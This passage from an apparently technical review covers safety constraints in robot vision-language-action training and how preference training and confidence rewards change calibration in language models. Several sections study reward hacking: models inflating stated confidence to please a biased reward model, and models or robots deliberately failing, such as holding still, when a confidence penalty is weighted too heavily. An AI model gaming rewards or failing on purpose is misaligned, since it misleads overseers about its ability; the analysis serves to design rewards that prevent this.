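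The constraint also changed how the robot failed. On tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions that almost no model could complete, FLaRe averaged 71.7 violations per attempt, SPOC 14.6 and SafeVLA 2.2. The SafeVLA robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then largely stop moving, whereas the LIBERO models that Jang and colleagues tested always started moving. SafeVLA's behaviour is close to what one would want from a robot that recognises it is failing, but it need not involve such recognition, because staying still scores better whenever moving risks a penalty and no reward is within reach.

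Evidence on new hazards is limited. Zhang and colleagues scored the models on five additional violation types proposed by GPT-4, and SafeVLA had a cost of 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original rules already caught between 95% and 100% of these violations, so few of them were new. Zhang and colleagues also describe a successful pick-up deployment on physical hardware but give no success or violation rates.

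### The objection to average-cost limits

A limit on average cost does not guarantee that any particular attempt is safe. In the two-route example, the policy meets its average limit of two unsafe events even though half of its attempts average four. Tayal and Nambi (2026) raise this objection in *ShieldVLA*. They also argue that the multiplier makes the robot too cautious where it is in no danger, because it penalises cost throughout training. They add that the multiplier tends to oscillate. The example shows why it might, since a small change around 0.075 switches the preferred route completely.

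*VLSA* (2025) makes a related objection and instead proposes a layer that needs no training and enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs. *SafeDojo* (2026) argues, however, that such layers need precise geometric models and camera calibration, which are impractical in open-ended settings.

ShieldVLA keeps the training but replaces the constant trade-off with a gate. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive when state $s$ is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. The value of a state is the worst margin along the safest available future:

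$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

A robot that is 10 cm from a glass and moving too fast to stop has a positive margin but a negative value, because no action can prevent a collision. ShieldVLA trains a safety critic network to estimate this value for each observation and action. The policy trains only on task reward when the estimate is above a threshold $\delta$, and only to raise the safety value when it is below.

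The margins come from a vision-language model, which scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi then fit those scores to labels that record whether each attempt was unsafe.

ShieldVLA was tested in five simulated environments: a car steering around obstacles, a wheeled TurtleBot, SafeVLA's navigation and fetch tasks, and a Franka arm reaching past a cylinder. Each table entry gives the success rate and average safety cost over 200 attempts.

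| Environment | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.7 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| TurtleBot | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Navigation | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Fetch | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Franka arm | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57% on average and raises success by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The success figure matches the table, but the cost figure doesn't quite match. Averaging the five percentage reductions gives about 47%, and comparing the summed costs gives 55%.

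Tayal and Nambi also define success differently, counting an attempt only if the robot reaches the goal without a single violation. A method can therefore score higher by avoiding violations, even if the robot reaches the goal no more often. The unconstrained model is a poor baseline for measuring how much safety constraints reduce success. Its navigation and fetch results are close to those of SPOC before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how ShieldVLA's success would compare with that of a model trained on reward alone.

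A test on the TurtleBot separates the effect of the gate from that of the safety critic. SafeVLA had a success rate of 34% and a cost of 14.6. When Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty, success was 33% and cost was 7.8. With the full method, success was 54% and cost was 6.9. Most of the reduction in cost therefore came with the new critic and its training signal, while nearly all of the gain in success came with the gate. This is good evidence for the claim about excessive caution, although it comes from one environment.

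The gate doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and task success. In the car environment, raising $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.20 made the robot keep a wider margin but lowered success from 46% to 37%. On the Franka arm, replacing the graded image scores with a simple collision signal similarly reduced cost from 3.5 to 1.2 and success from 45% to 25%. Violations still occur in every environment, and Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical rather than guaranteed.

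### Learning about collisions in a video model

Robots make mistakes as they learn through reinforcement learning, and some of those mistakes can break things. *SafeDojo* instead trains the robot in a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after a proposed sequence of actions. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.

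For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 candidate trajectories. Training compares their rewards and costs within the group and combines them with a multiplier, much as SafeVLA does. The cost is the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, rather than a sum over the whole attempt, and its limit is 0.2. A long stretch of safe movement therefore cannot dilute a short dangerous one. The limit still applies to an average over trajectories, and it is only as reliable as the predicted contacts.

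The tests used SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. With obstacles near the target object, as in training, SafeDojo's rate of success without collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's. With obstacles along the path, a layout absent from training, it was only competitive with the best method that did not use a world model. *SafeDojo* also reports the best average task success and safe success on five tasks with a physical Franka arm, in one of the few tests of this approach outside simulation. The training specific to that robot used only collision-free demonstrations, and all the unsafe examples came from simulation.

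### Successful attempts that are unsafe

Standard LIBERO scores would miss much of what these methods improve. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored ordinary LIBERO attempts for unsafe events without changing the tasks or the models. These events include contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object more than 5 mm, and tilting a held object more than 15 degrees in transport. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt rule does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack.

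Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO had average success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one rule. More successful policies were not reliably safer. For example, GR00T N1.7's success rate on LIBERO was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but only 72.0% of its attempts were safe, compared with 77.4% of OpenVLA's.

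Some of the thresholds are strict, and a 6 mm nudge to a neighbouring bowl would hardly matter in most kitchens, but not all the violations were marginal. Fan and colleagues also scored the worst violation in each attempt from 0 (no violation) to 1 (twice the threshold, for most rules). VLA-Adapter, the safest LIBERO policy, averaged 0.104 over all attempts. 18% of its attempts were unsafe, so the unsafe ones averaged about 0.58.

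Fan and colleagues used the same labels to train π0.5 with direct preference optimisation on the Spatial suite. This raised its share of safe attempts from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs.

Anyone who calibrates a robot's confidence has to decide whether it should predict success or safe success. Across LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, but only 77.6% of its attempts were safe. A confidence that matched its success rate would therefore overstate its chance of succeeding safely by at least 19 percentage points.

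### What the constraint does to confidence

The constrained objective rewards completed tasks and penalises unsafe events, but it does not depend on how well the robot's stated confidence matches the outcome. If a robot makes the same movements but reports a confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.9, its reward and penalty are unchanged. Any improvement in calibration is therefore a side effect, unless the designer adds a separate term for confidence.

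Suppose a robot reports a confidence of 0.90 on every attempt and succeeds in 80% of them. After safety training, it still reports 0.90, but its success rate may have risen or fallen.

| | Success rate | Confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| After, if caution prevents some completions | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| After, if fewer collisions end in failure | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

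The robot may be much safer in both cases, but its overconfidence doubles in one and halves in the other, even though it hasn't learned anything about its chance of success in either case.

In practice, fine-tuning will probably change action-token confidence, because that confidence comes from the action probabilities being trained. But training adjusts those probabilities according to reward and cost rather than the chance of success. In the two-route example with a limit of one unsafe event, the best policy gives the long route a probability of 0.75 and the short route 0.25, even though the long route succeeds 60% of the time and the short one 90%. If the limit were too loose to matter, the policy would give the short route a probability of 1, so its confidence would exceed the route's 90% success rate.

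ShieldVLA's safety critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation, not whether it will complete the task, so its output can't be used as a confidence estimate for task success. A robot in an empty room has an excellent safety value but may have no chance of finding the cup. The safety value can also be poor when success is likely, such as when the robot is closing its gripper on a glass near the edge of a table. The critic also assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible from that point on, whereas a success estimate has to reflect what the current policy will actually do.

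Even a perfect forecast of safety cost would be of limited use for predicting task success. The correlation between safety cost and success was only −0.39 under FLaRe and weaker still under SafeVLA. As a robot learns to fail without breaking anything, safe behavior becomes a weaker predictor of whether it will finish the task.

SafeVLA's training also estimates future task reward, which is closer to the value function that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues recommend as a confidence measure. But SafeVLA uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a guaranteed success 200 steps away would be worth only about 0.13, and the reward includes terms other than success. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to train the policy and do not test how well they predict success.

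Neither *SafeVLA* nor *ShieldVLA* reports ECE, a Brier score or any other comparison between confidence and task success. Tayal and Nambi use the term "calibration" and report AUROC only for the image-based safety scores. On SafeVLA's navigation task, those scores separated frames from safe and unsafe attempts with an AUROC of 0.548, barely above chance. *SafeDojo*'s five metrics cover task success, safe success, collision avoidance, contact time and execution time. The four main measures in *SafeVLA-Bench* cover success, safety, unsafe success and the severity of violations.

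Researchers could make the missing measurement with existing kinds of models by comparing action probabilities with outcomes before and after training. Both SafeVLA and SafeDojo provide these probabilities, because SafeVLA chooses among discrete actions and SafeDojo uses a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens. Zhang and colleagues list uncertainty estimation as future work, with the aim of switching to a more conservative policy when the model's uncertainty is high.

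## What preference training does to confidence in language models

Most robot action models build on language models, and researchers have studied the effect of preference training on calibration mainly in language models. Token-based models such as OpenVLA also choose actions from the same kind of probability distribution that language models use for text, and preference training changes that distribution.

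Preference training tends to make language models concentrate probability on fewer answers. Early tests fit well with the view, often repeated, that "RLHF makes models overconfident". Later results are more mixed, partly because the training also changes how often the answers are right.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF usually starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps.

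1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. It assumes that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one unit means about 73%.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

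The last step includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it started to increase its reward. In practice, developers apply the penalty to the log-probabilities of individual tokens instead of computing it exactly for whole answers, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains.

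Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with a loss that *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

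The loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. If training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of the rejected answer from 0.4 to 0.05, the loss still falls, and the remaining 0.65 goes to answers outside the comparison.

### How the optimum sharpens probabilities

The objective in the third step has an exact solution:

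$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is highest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is one unit higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the first answer's weight by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$, so the weights become 4.43 and 0.40. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08.

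The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same answers and rewards, the probability of the first answer becomes 0.71 if $\beta$ is 2, 0.80 if it is 1, and above 0.9999 if it is 0.1. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Training pushes a model toward this optimum, though the model may not reach it.

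Whether the sharpening makes the model overconfident depends on what the raters prefer. For example, a starting model that gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions, and gets 60 right, is calibrated on those questions. If the raters simply like the style of the favoured answers, training could raise that probability to 0.92 while the model still gets only 60 right, making it overconfident by 0.32.

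Now suppose the raters check the facts and always prefer the correct answer, and the training carries over fully to these questions. On the 60 questions the model already got right, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.92. On the other 40, it rises from 0.4 to 0.83. The model now gets all 100 right with an average confidence of 0.88, so it is *under*confident, even though the reward gap and $\beta$ are the same as before.

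Real preferences fall somewhere in between. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they use, and that much of this is probably random error. When disagreement is random error, giving extra weight to the majority works like a vote and can improve the answers. But if the choice is between two synonyms, a probability of 0.92 reflects an over-concentrated distribution, which makes the model less varied, rather than an inflated estimate of anything.

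### Early measurements of token probabilities

The first evidence came from a side experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which mainly studied language models without RLHF. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest of these models gave probabilities that matched their accuracy well, and calibration usually improved with model size. But versions trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated.

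Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on three different evaluations by applying a temperature of 2.5, which divides the log odds between any two answers by 2.5. In the two-answer example, this would lower 0.92 to 0.72 without changing which answer is more probable. The same temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and that its confidence still tracked its accuracy. The researchers described the work as a quick experiment, presented the results as calibration curves and warned that more intensive training might cause damage that a temperature cannot repair.

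OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) added to the concern that RLHF harms calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cited the report on this point and also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the size of the shift in calibration varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token.

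### Later results, including DPO

Slocum and colleagues tested DPO on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. On both tests, calibration was significantly worse after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which controls both how closely the model follows its starting version and how widely it spreads its probability. Their alternative sets the two separately. Spreading the probability a little more than DPO does raised accuracy and lowered calibration error on these questions, and spreading it further brought calibration error below that of the starting model. In open-ended conversation, however, quality eventually declined as the spread increased.

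In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three kinds of training on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using identical data from seven benchmarks. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". GRPO is a reinforcement learning method related to PPO.

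| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

In Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and average AUROC fell only under DPO, by 0.021. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that both methods degrade the reliability of confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. This could explain most of the fall under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8, and about two thirds of the fall under DPO. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO or DPO would do to a well-calibrated model.

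The strong result for supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to robot action models. Its training targets were correct labels, including labels for whether the model's own answers were right, so the model learned to predict correctness directly. Training on demonstrations doesn't teach a robot action model to do this.

ECE also doesn't measure a practical effect of sharpening, which Xie, Liu and Yao demonstrate with a system that looks up documents when confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, nearly all the confidences were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25.0% to 30.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. Operators need intermediate confidence values to adjust how cautious a system is.

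Sharpening is more severe in some models than in others. Without extra training, GLM-4, a nine-billion-parameter model in the same study, had an ECE of 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks. But its ECE was 0.315 on trivia questions without supporting documents, where it judged its own answers.

### Asking a model to state its confidence

A language model can also write its confidence as part of the answer, for example "80%". This number can differ a lot from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens.

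Tian and colleagues compared the two in five models trained with RLHF, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence, because the companies behind several of the models did not release token probabilities. For stated confidence, in one of their better prompts, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each and scored the guess with the highest probability. Each table cell gives the ECE of the sampled confidence, then that of the stated confidence.

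| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 14 of the 15 cases, and in 12 when the prompt asked for only one guess. Asking for alternatives probably helps for the same reason it helps people, who become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong.

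Improving calibration did not always make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured the models' accuracy on only the questions they were most confident about. By this measure, the four-guess prompt did worse than sampling for Claude 1 and Llama 2 on both TriviaQA and SciQ.

These results compare two ways of measuring confidence after RLHF. They don't show whether RLHF improved or worsened stated confidence, since that would require testing the same model before and after training.

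### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence models reported before and after training with PPO or DPO, using a scale from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Before this training, the models used a fairly wide range of scores, but afterwards they mostly chose scores near the top.

Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward model caused the overconfidence. To test this, they took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score to each answer. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The table shows how often a Llama-based reward model gave the higher reward to each version, before and after the retraining that Leng and colleagues propose.

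| Comparison | Version with higher reward | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse answer, no confidence added | Better answer | 83% | 82% |
| Same better answer, high and low confidence | High confidence | 97% | 64% |
| Same worse answer, high and low confidence | High confidence | 94% | 38% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high confidence | Better answer | 48% | 69% |

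The original reward model nearly always gave more reward for high confidence, even when the answer was bad. This reduced its accuracy at identifying the better answer from 83% to about chance. A language model trained on these rewards can increase its reward just by writing a higher confidence number.

### Two remedies and their results

The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. For each prompt $x$, Leng and colleagues attach a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to both the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, then minimise

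$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr)$$

Retraining teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Ordinary PPO then uses the retrained reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With $s$ for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

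$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.4 if it states 0.2. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 if the model states 0.9, and 0.6 if it states 0.2.

Neither method needs labels for which answers are correct, so both are easy to add to RLHF. Without those labels, however, they tie confidence to the reward model's scores. PPO-C also has a weakness of its own because its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$. Whenever the expected score is above average, the model gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of 1, even if 0.7 would be accurate. Rewards based on verified correctness can avoid this problem with a different formula.

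Leng and colleagues tested both remedies on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with six datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The ECE and accuracy figures below are averages of the published results over the six datasets.

| Model and prompt | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
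|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct | 0.43, 51.5% | 0.41, 54.1% | 0.37, 54.4% | 0.33, 53.6% |
| Llama, step by step | 0.35, 58.3% | 0.30, 64.4% | 0.26, 66.1% | 0.21, 65.8% |
| Mistral, direct | 0.40, 55.2% | 0.40, 55.7% | 0.33, 55.7% | 0.35, 55.1% |
| Mistral, step by step | 0.34, 61.8% | 0.34, 63.4% | 0.27, 63.5% | 0.30, 64.3% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with the model before RLHF, but their detailed results are mixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset and fell in the other 13. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average stated confidence rose by about one percentage point in each row of the table, from already very high starting levels of 93% to 96%. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 6 points, which offset much or all of the increase in confidence.

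A control experiment shows the damage from the biased reward model more clearly. Leng and colleagues kept the original reward model but added requests for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. Llama's average ECE rose to 0.46 with direct answers and 0.35 with step-by-step reasoning, both worse than with ordinary PPO. On the counting task, ECE and accuracy added up to exactly 1 and AUROC was 0.5, as expected if the model stated full confidence every time.

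Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-C lowered ECE in all 24 combinations and PPO-M lowered it in 23. Average accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of PPO's and often improved slightly. Scores on two tests of general conversation, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, also stayed close to PPO's.

Discrimination improved much less. Averaged over the datasets, AUROC rose clearly only for Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, from 0.56 to 0.60, although Leng and colleagues report consistently higher AUROC. In the other three comparisons, it changed little or fell, and stayed at or below 0.58. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence, without getting much better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

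A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on this point. For Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered average ECE from 0.33 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66. Some of the drop in ECE came from the additional data, since ordinary DPO on the same dataset reduced it to 0.24.

### What carries over to robots

Most robot action models do not state their confidence in words, so the results on token probabilities are more relevant to them. A robot's attempt includes no written confidence score for a reward model to favour, so PPO-M and PPO-C have nothing to adjust. Human raters might still prefer movements that look decisive, which could have a similar effect, but none of these experiments test that.

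Even the token results apply only partly to robots, because a robot's token probabilities describe its next movement, not an answer that is right or wrong. Suppose demonstrators pick up a mug by the handle 60% of the time and by the rim 40% of the time, and both grasps work 90% of the time. If preference training raises the probability of the handle grasp from 0.6 to 0.92, the robot's confidence ends up close to the 90% success rate, although it has learned only which grasp people prefer. If both grasps work half the time, the same change increases its overconfidence from 0.10 to 0.42.

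The effect of sharpening therefore depends on the robot model's initial confidence. UniVLA and NORA were underconfident on some LIBERO suites, so higher token probabilities could reduce their calibration error there. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's confidence was probably already close to the maximum, so unless training lowered it, a large change in calibration would require a change in the model's task success rate.

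## Rewards that score confidence as well as success

Reinforcement learning on a robot usually rewards completed tasks, not human preferences. The closest equivalent for language models is training on questions whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence.

Rewarding only success makes models more accurate but leaves them overconfident, so several groups have added a confidence term to the training objective. In language models, such terms have cut calibration error sharply, often with little loss of accuracy. If the confidence term is weighted too heavily, however, a model can score better by choosing an action that is sure to fail than by making a real attempt.

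### Training on correctness alone

Most of these experiments use GRPO, in which the model samples a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

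Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it was almost equally confident in all its answers.

It is less clear whether the model's calibration got worse. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of its token-based confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues base their claim that calibration got worse on a measure that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. That measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their published formula, it could never be larger than ECE, so they probably weighted the groups differently.

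A correctness reward doesn't keep the model's probabilities spread out. A model scores equally well whether it puts all its probability on one correct answer or spreads it over several, so the reward allows collapse onto a single answer but doesn't require it. Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that the optimal model is the collapsed one. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends toward collapse. Reinforcing a token that is already likely usually concentrates the distribution, while reinforcing an unlikely one tends to spread it out. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model samples the likely one nine times as often, so training has more chances to reinforce it.

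Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 common-sense questions or 500 content-moderation decisions, then tested it on the same dataset and a related one. They measured confidence as the probability of the final decision token. The table averages their published results over the three models and four test datasets, and includes their own method, which changes the loss on the decision token.

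| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with the decision-token loss | 86.3% | 0.085 |

The starting models got 19.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.182. After GRPO, they got 14.0% wrong and had an ECE of 0.133. The error rate and ECE were close both times because the models were nearly certain of almost every answer. GRPO lowered the ECE by making more answers correct, while the models' confidence did not change.

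The evidence that rewarding correctness alone harms calibration is clearer on unfamiliar questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, training on correctness alone barely changed accuracy, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but raised the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.40 to 0.46. A robot trained on task success in one set of scenes could have the same problem in another.

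Yaldiz and colleagues also investigated why GRPO failed to correct the overconfidence. They sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models, and in 95% to almost 100% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces, and these models produced almost no hesitant answers. When the model's written reasoning was replaced with reasoning that led to a different decision, the model switched to the new decision in at least 92% of cases, again with near certainty. The model therefore seems to copy its decision from the conclusion of the reasoning without assessing whether that conclusion is right. This explanation may not apply to robot models that output movements directly, because they produce no written reasoning.

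### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

Damani and colleagues had the model write a confidence after its answer and subtracted the Brier score from the correctness reward. They call this method RLCR. With $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0), $c$ for the stated confidence and a weight $w$, which is 1 in RLCR, the reward is

$$R = y - w\,(y-c)^2$$

If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is

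$$E[R] = p - w\left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right]$$

The confidence $c$ appears only in $(c-p)^2$, so the best report is $c = p$, whatever the weight. PPO-C's linear adjustment lacks this property. An accurate report leaves an expected reward of

$$V(p) = p - w\,p(1-p)$$

At $w = 1$ this equals $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. Heavier weights can reverse the incentive, as the table shows.

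| Success probability | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $w = 2$, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores −0.12, while one that always fails and reports a confidence of 0 scores 0. Any success rate between 0 and 50% scores worse than always failing. A robot with a 40% chance of completing a difficult grasp could increase its reward by holding its arm still and reporting a confidence of 0. The slope of $V$ is $1 - w + 2wp$, which is never negative when $w$ is at most 1.

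Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They derive conditions for any pair of rewards, $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. One condition requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero. With the Brier penalty, these rewards are $1-w$ and 0, which again gives $w \le 1$. In their experiments on practical datasets, language models could learn to fail selectively when the reward allowed it, and rewards that met the conditions made this less likely.

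The logarithmic score, another common way to reward accurate probabilities, can make certain failure more rewarding than a small chance of success at any positive weight. It has no lower bound, and its penalty for uncertainty rises steeply as $p$ moves away from zero. Added to the correctness reward with a weight of 1, it gives a policy with $p = 0.2$ an expected reward of about −0.30, compared with 0 for certain failure.

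Tan and colleagues found rewards that avoid the problem and also penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of success is 0.6, reporting 0.8 lowers the expected reward by about 0.077, and reporting 0.4 lowers it by about 0.038. Under the Brier penalty, either error lowers it by 0.04. A designer who cares more about preventing accidents than about avoiding unnecessary interruptions might prefer the asymmetric reward.

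Even a weight of 1 can weaken the incentive to succeed. A correct answer then earns only $2c$ more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence $c$, so the difference is 0.1 at $c = 0.05$. It disappears at $c = 0$, which *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies as a weakness when training language models that use tools. The paper's proposed alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. GRPO's rescaling within each group also partly offsets this weakness.

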